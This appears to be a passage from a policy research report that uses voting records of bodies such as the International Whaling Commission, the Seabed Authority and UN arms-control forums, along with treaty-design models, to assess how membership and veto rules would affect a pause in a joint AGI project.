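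Anti-whaling governments also recruited new members again, largely in Europe, and in 2007 the IWC reaffirmed the moratorium. In 2018 Japan proposed resuming commercial whaling and lost by 41 votes to 27, according to DiLorenzo. Japan's vice-minister for fisheries threatened that the country would leave (Barnett 2018, *Japan's commercial whaling bid rejected by IWC*), and it left the following year.

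The same rule has blocked new protection for whales. Several South American states have sought a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic since 1999. The proposal got 39 votes for and 25 against in 2018, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. In 2024 the vote was 40 to 14, with three abstentions, according to The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling*. Ghana News Agency's *South Atlantic whale sanctuary proposal fails by one vote at IWC* reported that this was one vote short.

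| Year | Proposal | For–against | Share in favour | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Set commercial catches at zero | 25–7 | 78% | 24 | Passed |
| 2006 | Declare the ban unnecessary | 33–32 | 51% | 33 | Passed |
| 2018 | Resume commercial whaling | 27–41 | 40% | 51 | Failed |
| 2018 | Create a South Atlantic sanctuary | 39–25 | 61% | 48 | Failed |
| 2024 | Create a South Atlantic sanctuary | 40–14 | 74% | 41 | Failed |

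If one of the 14 opponents had abstained in 2024, the sanctuary would have passed with 40 votes out of 53. If Japan had still been a member and voted no, the proposal would have fallen two votes short. Japan's departure therefore made new restrictions slightly easier to pass, although they would no longer apply to Japan.

Japan's former allies kept pushing their case without it. In autumn 2026, when the IWC had 89 members, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a way to resume commercial whaling, co-sponsored by Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo. Grenada withdrew the proposal on the last day of the meeting (Kessler 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*). The sanctuary proposal also failed again.

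The whaling ban has never covered every country. Norway objected to it and kills more than 500 minke whales a year, Iceland has hunted under a reservation, and Japan now hunts in its own coastal waters, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. Japan also objected at first, but withdrew its objection in the 1980s after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters, so the vote alone did not bind the country the ban most affected. The remaining hunts are small, though, and a campaigner quoted by Mongabay credits the moratorium with saving the great whales from extinction.

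### How the Seabed Authority can approve a mine that most members oppose

The Seabed Authority is a different kind of test, because its membership was wide from the start. Every state that joins the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea automatically becomes a member. Membership reached 172, including the European Union, after Kyrgyzstan and Cambodia joined, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

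An assembly of all the members sets general policy, but a council of 36 decides on applications to mine. The council has four seats for large consumers of the minerals, four for the largest investors in seabed mining, four for major exporters, six for developing states with special interests, and eighteen filled mainly to balance representation among regions. For voting, the consumers, investors and exporters each form a chamber, and the developing states among the other 24 members form a fourth.

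A company that wants to mine submits a plan to the Authority's 41-member commission of legal and technical experts. Under a 1994 agreement that amended the Authority's rules to suit rich countries, a plan the experts recommend goes ahead unless the council rejects it by two thirds of those voting, including a majority in every chamber. If the council doesn't decide in time, normally within 60 days, the plan counts as approved. If the experts don't recommend a plan, it goes ahead only if the council votes to approve it.

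Suppose 34 of the 36 council members vote to reject a recommended mining plan, and the two that support it are both investors. The four-member investors' chamber splits two to two, short of the majority needed to reject the plan, so it stands. France and Germany back a pause and will hold two of the chamber's seats in 2027, and South Korea will hold another. Even if every other chamber agreed with them, France and Germany would need South Korea or the fourth investor to stop a recommended plan.

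The Seabed Authority's chambers protect a few states with large interests from being outvoted, however many others join. A cautious state that joins may win a regional seat, but joining doesn't make it a major investor. In the IWC, by contrast, every newcomer's vote counted equally towards the three-quarters majority, so a recruitment drive could change the result.

By contrast, the council can adopt rules for commercial mining only by consensus, so any member can hold them up, and they remain unfinished. In 2021 Nauru tried to end the delay on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. It invoked a clause that gives the council two years to finish the rules once a state's company plans to apply to mine. After that, the council has to consider an application even if the rules are unfinished.

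The deadline passed in July 2023. That month the council said that commercial mining should not go ahead without rules, but it had no power to remove the clause. At the July 2026 meeting, Nauru (now listed in the Authority's proceedings as Naoero) complained that there was still no deadline for finishing the rules. Talks that month again ended without a complete set of rules (Hutchins 2026, *Deep-sea mining talks end without a framework... again*).

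No company had yet applied to the Authority to mine commercially, so the members had kept the industry waiting without voting for a pause. This delay was less secure than the whaling ban, because if the experts recommended approving even one application, the burden would fall on those who wanted to block it.

### The developing states on each side

Support for a formal pause has grown quickly. In March 2023, The Rio Times listed 14 governments that had publicly supported a moratorium, precautionary pause or ban. The number reached 32 by August 2024, according to IPS's *Pivotal Shift at Seabed Authority* (2024), and 38 by July 2025, according to Common Dreams. By the end of July 2026 it was 46, or 27% of the Seabed Authority's members.

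Many of the additions are developing countries. Fiji, Palau, Samoa, Vanuatu, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and Panama were early supporters. Guatemala, Honduras and Tuvalu joined them in 2024, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nations discuss deep seabed mining in international waters amid growing concerns* (2024). Brazil and Mexico are now on the list, and Madagascar, Malawi, Mauritius, Mozambique and the Republic of the Congo joined recently. Most had belonged to the Authority for years before they changed their position.

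Nauru is the most determined opponent of a pause. It told the July meeting that calls for one have no basis in the convention, and that precaution doesn't justify an indefinite ban. Uganda said the rules should enable mining, not defer it forever, and China wanted the mining code to take priority. Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan fell in between, wanting the code finished but with institutions and safeguards in place to manage mining.

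Some of the caution is self-interested. A consultants' report cited at the meeting found that South Africa, Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could each lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in taxes on their own mines if seabed mining starts. Members are supposed to share the benefits of seabed mining, but some delegates expected the Authority's income to be small. A poor country with its own mines may therefore gain more from a pause than from its share of the profits. A small island state that sponsors a mining company may do better if the industry starts.

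Forty-six states are also far too few to impose a moratorium. A general policy needs two thirds of the votes in the assembly, which would be 115 if every member voted. Only 85 member states came to the July session, just under half and too few for a formal vote. If a vote were held with turnout that low, though, the 46 committed governments would be much closer to a two-thirds majority.

A state's vote on one pause is also weak evidence of how it will vote on another. In July 2026, Palau's president told the Authority that a precautionary pause is a form of leadership. Two months later, Palau co-sponsored the proposal to reopen commercial whaling.

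### The United States goes around the Authority

The United States never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law, including permits for international waters. The Metals Company applied through its American subsidiary. In July 2026 the US told the Authority's members that the convention's mining rules are a contract among its parties and don't limit an outsider's freedom to use the high seas. It also argued that long delays and broad moratoriums carry their own risks.

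By late September the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American agency in charge, had certified the company's exploration application. Conservation groups sued, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company still needed an exploration licence and a permit to mine commercially, and expected a decision on both by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The exploration leases that the US government awarded in November cover 31.5 million acres of American waters, where the Authority has no say, according to Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*.

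The Authority's members condemned unilateral mining but could not agree to ask an international tribunal for an opinion on it. The council also extended an exploration contract held by one of the company's subsidiaries, according to Greenpeace International's *Deep sea mining moratorium support surges to 46 countries* (2026). Greenpeace told the July meeting that the company had drawn on data gathered under the Authority's contracts for its application to Washington. If so, the company used its participation in the Authority's system to prepare to bypass it.

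One observer group at the meeting blamed such challenges partly on slow progress on the rules. The delay probably made the American route more attractive to a company that had waited years to start. It explains less about the actions of the US government, which wants minerals that don't come from rivals and might have acted even if the Authority had finished its rules on time.

A state outside the convention may still have obligations. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, separates the convention's rules on who may mine from its rules on pollution. The paper argues that duties to prevent harm and assess it beforehand bind the United States through customary law, the rules that states come to accept through practice. Mining stirs up sediment that drifts beyond any licensed area. But a duty to limit pollution is much weaker than a duty to delay mining.

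### How closely these cases resemble AI

Few states could hunt whales on a large scale in 1982, just as few can train frontier AI now. Most of the governments that voted for the whaling ban gave up nothing. The International Whaling Commission offered its non-whaling members no share of the catch, so its record can't show how newcomers to a joint AGI project would vote once they had a stake in it.

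The Seabed Authority is closer in this respect, because its poorer members expect a share of the profits and many still want to wait. This gives some reason to hope that development-first states would support a pause. But these members are giving up only a small, uncertain income from an industry that doesn't exist, and some would be protecting their own mines from competition. Access to a powerful AI system would probably be worth more to them.

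Both bodies are also slow. The whaling ban took ten years to pass and more than three to take effect. Whale numbers fell gradually during that time, and scientists could count them. The seabed rules are three years past their deadline. In a joint AGI project, delays like these would let training continue if that were the default, but would halt it if each run needed approval.

Whaling was hard to monitor. Soviet fleets concealed the killing of nearly 180,000 whales over several decades, even though their factory ships were huge. A mining vessel that works over a known mineral field for months should be easier to track. Large data centres are visible too, but inspectors can't tell from outside whether the machines are training a new model or serving customers.

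The right to object is the part of the whaling system that would work worst in a joint AGI project. Norway's hunt kills several hundred whales a year from a species that can sustain it, and the ban still protects other whales. An AI pause could hardly allow such an exception, for the same reason it could hardly give some members later deadlines, as the Montreal Protocol did. Without the right to object, a reluctant member might leave instead, as Japan did. Japan took only its own whaling fleet with it, but if the United States left, the project would lose most of its computing power.

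## What happened when bodies that need consensus took in new members?

Older members did most of the blocking in three arms-control bodies where every member has to agree, although under that rule a single newcomer could also block a pause in an AGI project. India and Pakistan, which stopped two nuclear agreements at the Conference on Disarmament, had belonged to it or its predecessors since the 1960s. Russia, which did the most to weaken talks on autonomous weapons in 2026, inherited a seat that the Soviet Union took in the early 1980s. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on exports of arms and sensitive technology, better supports the worry about new members, because its Western founders let Russia in and Russia later obstructed them.

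### India and the nuclear test ban

The Conference on Disarmament, in Geneva, is the main forum for negotiating worldwide arms treaties. It decides everything by consensus, including its yearly programme of work and the admission of new members. On 17 June 1996 it grew from 38 members to 61 by admitting 23 states at once, including Austria, Bangladesh, Iraq, Israel, Senegal, South Africa and both Koreas. The United States had held up the enlargement for almost three years because Iraq was on the list. Five more states joined in 1999, but Yugoslavia's seat lapsed, so the Conference now has 65 members.

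The members were then finishing a treaty to ban all nuclear test explosions, which they had been negotiating since January 1994. Three days after the enlargement, India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, announced that India could not subscribe to the treaty as it stood. In August India refused to let the Conference adopt the text or send it to the UN General Assembly.

India objected that the treaty set no timetable for the nuclear powers to give up their weapons. It also objected that the treaty banned explosions but not laboratory experiments or computer simulations, so states that had already tested many bombs could keep improving them. India cited its security, with China and Pakistan as neighbours, and opposed a clause that prevented the treaty from taking effect unless India ratified it.

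India's complaint about laboratory work resembles Pakistan's warning in 2026 that pacing AI must not become gatekeeping. Both governments feared a limit that would preserve the leaders' advantage. India's complaint was at least partly sincere, since it had called for an end to nuclear testing as early as 1954. But India also wanted to remain free to develop nuclear weapons, and it tested them in May 1998.

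The other members got around India's veto in about three weeks. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which can decide by vote, and the Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to three, with five abstentions. Only Bhutan and Libya voted with India, so most developing countries supported the ban.

The treaty's own terms have delayed it for much longer. Britain, China and Russia insisted that it not take effect without India, Israel and Pakistan. The drafters therefore required ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors and belonged to the Conference on 18 June 1996, the day after it was enlarged. Any one of these states can hold up the treaty by not ratifying it.

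Sixteen of the 44 were newcomers, so enlargement added many potential vetoes, but it made little difference to the result. After Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing: those of China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Of these nine states, only Israel and North Korea had joined the Conference in 1996. Without the enlargement, the list would have had 28 states, and seven of them would still have been holding up the treaty.

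The treaty has had some effect anyway. In the 25 years after it opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested nuclear weapons, and a worldwide network of sensors monitors for explosions. But members can't demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect. A joint AGI project that announced a pause while waiting for every important state to ratify it could similarly end up with a widely respected norm but no right to inspect a suspicious data centre.

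### Pakistan and bomb material

The Conference has made even less progress on a treaty to stop the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The General Assembly asked for one in 1993, and in 1995 the Conference agreed on terms for negotiating it. Talks opened in 1998 but lasted only a few weeks. For most of the next decade, China wanted parallel negotiations on weapons in space, and the United States refused.

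On 29 May 2009 all the members finally adopted a programme of work that included the negotiations. Pakistan accepted this but then refused to approve the steps to carry it out, and it has blocked the talks ever since. It argues that a ban on future production would leave India with larger existing stocks than Pakistan. It also objects to a 2008 decision by nuclear exporters to let India buy fuel abroad, which in Pakistan's view frees India's own uranium for bombs.

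Size alone did not prevent agreement in the Conference, though it may have slowed it. The timing is consistent with enlargement making agreement harder, since the Conference completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, four years before it grew, and has not completed a treaty since the test ban. Under the unanimity formula, going from 38 members to 65 should also make agreement rarer. But the members known to have blocked these talks (China, Pakistan and the United States) all had nuclear weapons and had all joined before 1996. In May 2009 the newcomers, including Israel, North Korea and Syria, accepted the same programme as everyone else.

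Pakistan's veto has also been harder to get around than India's. The General Assembly set up groups of experts to discuss the treaty, but governments didn't move the negotiations to the Assembly as they had moved the test ban. Britain, France, Russia and the United States had already announced that they had stopped making this material for weapons. India would be unlikely to join a treaty without Pakistan, so such a treaty would mostly bind states that had stopped anyway.

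It is also unclear how many other governments oppose a production ban but rely on Pakistan to block the talks. India and Israel have their own reasons to dislike a ban, and neither has to say so while Pakistan is objecting. If Pakistan gave way, another state might object instead.

### Who wants limits on autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons are closer to the subject because they concern limits on a use of AI. These weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Since May 2014, governments have discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary bombs. The convention has 128 member states and also works by consensus.

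Progress has been slow, and Human Rights Watch (2024) blames a handful of military powers, notably India, Israel, Russia and the United States, for repeatedly blocking proposals to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but the governments' own statements largely support its account. According to the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), Russia's delegate opposed any binding instrument and any moratorium on developing or using the weapons in November 2023, arguing that they can make fewer errors than human operators. The American delegate said the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument.

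All four of these states had joined the convention by the end of 1995, when it had fewer than half its present members. The countries that joined later were mostly smaller ones with less at stake, and they have tended to favour limits.

The General Assembly has voted on the subject every year since 2023:

| Year | For–against–abstaining | India | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152–4–11 | Against | For | Against |
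| 2024 | 166–3–15 | Abstained | For | Against |
| 2025 | 164–6–7 | For | Against | Against |

In October 2026 the resolution won 163 votes in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Resistance has little to do with a country's level of development. The fifteen countries that abstained in 2024 included Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, which have reason to want any weapon that might hold off Russia. In 2025, Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, while Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Burundi was the only African state in either group. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan neither opposed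 nor abstained.

India moved from opposition to support in two years, but it gave up less than the table suggests. India (2024) explained its abstention by saying that the expert group under the convention was already dealing with the full range of concerns. After voting yes a year later, India (2025) thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns and repeated that the convention was the right forum, because it aimed at "striking a balance between military necessity and humanitarian imperatives". It also noted that the expert group works by consensus and has not prejudged whether its result will be binding. Because of the consensus rule, India can support the resolution every year and still veto a treaty.

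The United States moved the other way. In 2023 it supported the resolution, as long as the talks stayed under the convention. By 2025 it opposed a text that only encouraged further exchanges and asked the convention's members to finish their draft elements "with a view to future negotiations". A ranking of the two governments based on their 2023 votes would have been in the wrong order two years later.

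A vote for more discussion, like a signature on the Call for Control, is weak evidence. The number of states that want binding rules is a better measure. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that campaigners count 130 such states worldwide, with only about a dozen against. A ban might require little even of these 130, since most have no such weapons to give up.

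In another vote on the same day in 2025, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Britain and France had not opposed the resolution on autonomous weapons, and both signed the Paris Call on AI safety a year later. Nuclear powers generally dislike outside demands about their arsenals, so the votes don't prove that Britain and France want machines to launch missiles. But two governments that are fairly cautious about AI opposed a limit on their own systems, while most states without nuclear weapons supported it or abstained.

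### The Review Conference of November 2026

António Guterres wanted governments to launch treaty negotiations by the end of 2026, and there was some reason to hope they would. In September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In 1995 the convention's members had also banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies put them into general use.

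The members met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

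*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text then shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and some of the details come from delegates talking in the corridors. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening every operative part was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The alternatives "consider and formulate" for "negotiate" and "instrument" for "protocol" had also appeared.

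On Friday the majority began to make concessions. The proposed protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably end up as a protocol, and a later change dropped that presumption. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text still included a plan to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, leaving open whether it would be binding.

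Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement but admitted that the glass was either half full or half empty. A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* pointed out that a protocol is still possible and that the deadline is short. But the new talks have the same consensus rule and members as the old ones, so Russia or the United States can stop them again.

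A vote would have produced a different outcome. If all 98 supporters were members of the convention and every member voted, they would have had 77% of the votes. That is enough for a two-thirds majority (86 votes) and just enough for the three-quarters majority that the International Whaling Commission requires (96 votes).

Being outvoted would not have bound Russia, however, because members of this convention choose which of its protocols to join. The veto therefore gives members more power than they need to protect themselves. Russia could have let the others write a protocol and refused to join it. By blocking the talks, it also prevented the others from making rules for themselves in the forum where the main military powers are present.

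Russia told the UN in 2023 that all the key states developing these weapons take part in the convention's expert group, and that moving the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. This is an argument for keeping the consensus rule, since a treaty negotiated without those states might change little on the battlefield. But their participation is useful only if they might eventually agree to something, and after twelve years of talks this looks less likely than it did.

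The majority already has another forum, the General Assembly, whose 2024 resolution set up consultations in New York open to every UN member. The resolution's sponsors could have outvoted the opponents and ordered treaty negotiations, but they didn't, which Human Rights Watch attributes to vigorous opposition, notably from the United States. They evidently valued American participation more than a stronger text. So a powerful state can weaken a proposal without a veto if the others think its participation is worth a concession.

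In the 1990s, supporters of a ban on landmines gave up on the convention and negotiated their own treaty, which they signed in 1997. The major military powers China, India, Russia and the United States never joined. The treaty still made landmines less respectable and reduced their use, and in 2025 the General Assembly backed it by 159 votes to one. But by then several members were reportedly planning to leave, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made mines attractive again to Russia's neighbours. India abstained, saying that it was committed to eliminating mines eventually and that cost-effective alternatives able to serve the same defensive purpose would make this considerably easier. A government could similarly support the goal of a pause in frontier AI without saying when it would accept one.

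### Russia inside the Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, a Western committee called COCOM restricted exports of strategic technology to communist countries. Each of its 17 members could veto another's sale of a listed item to the Soviet bloc. This was in effect a safety veto, because a sale could not go ahead by default. COCOM closed in 1994.

Its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia and several of its former allies. The members keep common lists of weapons and of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, but each government decides for itself what to export. Adding an item to the lists takes consensus, so one member's objection is enough to keep a new technology off them.

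India joined the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 as its 42nd member. It wanted recognition as a responsible exporter and easier access to technology, and it still cites its participation as evidence of its commitment to controlling arms exports. The members' discussions are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how India has argued, but governments and analysts who complain about obstruction mostly blame Russia. This is some evidence against the worry that a development-first state will use its veto, but it is weak because the controls restrict what India sells more than what it builds for itself.

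Russia's membership had advantages at first. Russia was a major arms exporter that the others wanted to restrain, and for about 25 years the members, including Russia, kept adding items to the lists. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the other members imposed sanctions on it and stopped supplying much of the technology it wanted. Russia then had a strong reason to oppose new controls, and it held up most of the substantial ones. The others couldn't expel it, because that would also have needed consensus.

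The harm from admitting Russia appeared a generation later, when its interests had changed. Founders of a joint AGI project who checked only a candidate's current views would miss the risk that those views change later. The founders' own views can change too, as the American reversal on autonomous weapons shows.

Like-minded members responded by working out controls among themselves and putting them into national law. From 2023 Britain, Canada, France, Japan and Spain adopted similar restrictions on quantum computers and advanced chip technology. The United States followed in September 2024, and let exporters send many of these items, without a licence, to countries that had adopted equivalent rules. In 2025 the European Union expanded its common list to include items that the Wassenaar members had been unable to agree on.

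This worked reasonably well because a few allied countries make most of the technology. But exporters have to follow several national lists that don't quite match, and some governments have little legal power to control an item that no international body has listed. Members outside the allied group, such as India, haven't committed to follow rules they didn't help write, so a buyer may be able to go to them instead.

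### Stakes, and the price of another forum

Pakistan has both blocked limits on weapons and pushed for them. It blocks a treaty on bomb material, which it produces, but in 2013 it was the first state to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, where its richer rival India was likely to have the advantage. In November 2026 it told the Review Conference that the conference's decision "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Pakistan's level of economic development was the same in both forums, but the first limit would take away a weapon it relied on, while the second would deny one to India.

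Having a stake doesn't explain every vote. Burundi has no known programme to build autonomous weapons, and Nicaragua's abstention probably had more to do with its friendship with Russia than with its own army. But neither country held up the talks. Being the only government to block a popular proposal is embarrassing and can be damaging, so a government usually needs a strong reason to do it.

This record suggests that under consensus the states most likely to block an AI pause are those with frontier training to protect, above all the United States and China. Adding Barbados or Kenya would matter much less. But the comparison is too reassuring, because a state that joined a joint AGI project would get a stake in the systems it was being asked to pause, whereas Senegal did not acquire nuclear weapons by joining the Conference on Disarmament.

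Moving the decision to another forum would also be harder for a joint AGI project than it was for the test ban. Australia needed only the text of the treaty and a majority in the General Assembly. Members who wanted to pause the project despite one state's veto could pass a resolution there, but the training run would continue unless they could withdraw their own machines, money or staff.

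## What does a small coalition gain, and what does it lose by leaving states out?

A few cautious states can probably agree on a stricter pause than a large and varied group can. But their pause achieves little if a state outside the group can build what the members have stopped building. Export controls have the same limit. After Russia obstructed the Wassenaar Arrangement, allies wrote their own controls, and they could act as a small group because they make most of the controlled technology.

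### Starting small and growing

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) makes the best-known argument for starting small. It argues that an organisation that begins with a few committed states, and admits others as they become willing, will tend to reach deeper cooperation than one that begins with many members. Cooperation is deeper when members change their behaviour more. In the paper's model, members vote by a two-thirds majority on a single policy for everyone.

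An example along these lines shows how the order in which states join can matter even if none of them changes its mind. Eleven states each want a pause of a different length, from zero to ten months in one-month steps, and each prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal. A decision needs eight votes. If all eleven start together and work continues by default, the state that wants three months has the deciding vote. It prefers no pause to one of more than six months, so no pause longer than six months can pass.

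Now suppose the five keenest states start alone, agree on an eight-month pause, and admit the other six while that pause is in force. Shortening it takes eight votes, so the state that wants seven months has the deciding vote, and it will refuse anything under six. The same states with the same opinions now keep a pause of at least six months, because they are voting on a change to an existing pause. The whaling ban survived for the same reason after states that opposed it joined.

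The plan works only if the founders' pause stays in force while the newcomers arrive. If it lapses and needs renewal, the default goes back to no pause and the founders lose their advantage. The plan also requires states that dislike the pause to join anyway, or to wait outside until they change their minds. The European Community began with six states in 1958 and took almost fifty years to reach 27 members, but the wait did it little harm because the countries outside couldn't undo its common market by keeping their own tariffs. A state outside an AI pause could undermine it by training models while it waited.

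### Treaties that have to enforce themselves

In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), Barrett doubts that a large group can hold together when a lot is at stake. No court can force a state to join a treaty, so the treaty has to make joining worthwhile. In Barrett's model, the members' only threat against a state that stays out is to stop cooperating, and the threat works only if they would carry it out. Barrett first made the argument in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994).

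In the 1998 model, a country that cooperates gets *dz* − *c*, where *z* is the number of countries cooperating, *d* is what each of them adds to every cooperating country's welfare, and *c* is the welfare a country gives up by cooperating. A country that doesn't cooperate gets *bz*. In the simplest case, *b* equals *d*, so outsiders benefit as much as members do.

Suppose ten states could pause, each state's pause is worth 1 to every state, and a state gives up 3.5 by pausing. If all ten pause, each gains 6.5. If one leaves, it gains 9, and the other nine still gain 5.5 each by staying paused. The nine would be worse off if they all resumed, and the leaver knows this, so the ten-state pause would not hold. A pause among four of the ten would hold. If one left, the other three would each lose 0.5 by staying paused, so they would resume and the leaver would gain nothing.

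If pausing costs 9.5 instead, all ten states can sustain the pause, because if one left, the other nine would lose by continuing it. But each state then gains only 0.5, for a total of 5, compared with the 65 that a full pause would have brought in the first case. In general, the threat to resume is credible with *N* members only if *d*(*N* − 1) is no greater than *c*. Barrett concludes that a self-enforcing treaty can sustain full cooperation among about 200 countries only when the total gains are small.

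Barrett's formula assumes that each additional state adds the same benefit, which may not be true of a frontier pause. Suppose a single dangerous system is enough for a disaster, so the pause protects nobody unless all ten states join. If one left, the other nine would each be giving up 3.5 for no benefit, so they would resume development, and the state that left would lose the 6.5 it had gained from the pause. The ten-state pause therefore holds even though the gains are large. But every state has to believe in the danger, since one that expected to win the race safely might leave anyway. And if a pause with a single gap is worthless, a four-state pause would be useless even though it would be easier to agree on.

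*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a later model with a more hopeful result. In this model, members cooperate only partly, and a small coalition can grow large over time. Broad, shallow agreements that expire soon leave everyone better off than narrow, deep ones that last. The model concerns a good that builds up gradually, such as protection from climate change, where every small cut in emissions helps. A short worldwide pause that governments kept renewing might work in the same way, but a worldwide limit too loose to stop dangerous training would not.

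### Different commitments for different members

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces the conflict between breadth and depth to the assumption that every member must follow the same policy. A reluctant newcomer then weakens the policy for everyone. If each state can have its own pollution limit, two committed states have no reason to relax theirs when a third joins, because the third wants to keep polluting but gains nothing if the others pollute more.

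In Gilligan's example, four states would each emit one unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit two. One of the four proposes a treaty that sets a separate limit for each member. The table shows the best deal the proposer can get with and without the fifth state.

| Emissions | No treaty | Treaty among all five | Treaty without the fifth state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing state | 1 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
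| Each of three others | 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Fifth state | 2 | 1.34 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 2.2 | 3.5 |

If the treaty leaves out the reluctant fifth state, the three ordinary members cut by two thirds instead of almost nine tenths. They accept the larger cut in the wider treaty because the fifth state is cutting too.

The result also depends on the assumption, which Gilligan concedes is a limitation, that no state cuts anything until every invited state has accepted. A state that refuses therefore can't benefit from the others' cuts in the meantime. Without that rule, the fifth state would prefer to stay out, because it is better off when the other four cut and it doesn't.

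Whether states can make different commitments under a pause depends on what the pause restrains. A joint project's own training run either stops or continues for all members alike. Gilligan accepts that the trade-off is real in such cases, and gives the example of a currency union, whose members share one money supply.

Members' national programmes could have different limits under a rule meant to slow the total growth of computing power, but not under one meant to prevent any system above a dangerous level, because everyone's safety would then depend on the loosest limit. Staggered deadlines like the Montreal Protocol's fail for the same reason. Below the dangerous level, members could still differ in how much they train, what they pay and how soon they open their data centres to inspectors. Gilligan's reply therefore removes much of the disadvantage of admitting a small developer, but not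 that of admitting a state that insists on training at the frontier.

### What the statistics show

In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested the trade-off on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols that any country could ratify. They recorded whether each text contained certain features and counted the countries that had ratified it by 2006. They then used a negative binomial regression, which suits counts, to estimate how much each feature changed the number of ratifications, allowing for the treaty's age and subject.

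| Feature of the treaty | Estimated effect on ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No clear effect |
| Enforcement | No clear effect |
| Procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Assistance open to all members | 79% more |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |

A pause is a very specific target, so the first row suggests that fewer states would join it. The rows on monitoring and enforcement look encouraging, but Bernauer and colleagues can't rule out that most such clauses in environmental treaties are nominal, and states would find it harder to ignore inspectors inside a data centre. The sample also excludes every treaty that governments failed to negotiate, which were presumably among the most demanding. The effect of assistance for developing countries is so large that it probably reflects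 more than the money, since drafters who want almost every country to join are more likely to offer help.

A count of ratifications also gives every country the same weight. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had 109 ratifications in this data, well above the 64 that the regression predicted, but the United States never ratified it. In a pause on frontier AI development, the absence of the United States would matter more than the participation of all those extra countries.

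The evidence from trade is less favourable to large groups. Gilligan points out that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60% of the world's market economies. Its founders didn't keep out protectionist states such as India for the sake of a deeper agreement. But Bearce and Eldredge, in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, found that the effect of GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, on trade between members declined as membership grew. They used gravity models, which predict trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them, and then estimate what membership adds. Both findings could be right because, as the working-paper version points out, a trade-off that is absent when an organisation starts may appear as it grows. Later members may also have had less to gain once the founders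 had cut their highest tariffs.

### Did enlargement slow the European Union?

Researchers disagree about whether enlargement has slowed lawmaking in the European Union, although its records are unusually detailed. Hertz and Leuffen (2011), in *Too Big to Run?*, examined all the directives, regulations and decisions that the European Commission proposed between 1976 and 2006. They used Cox regression, which estimates how different factors change the chance that a pending proposal passes at any given moment. They found that a larger membership slowed lawmaking, and attributed this to the extra effort of organising a decision among more governments.

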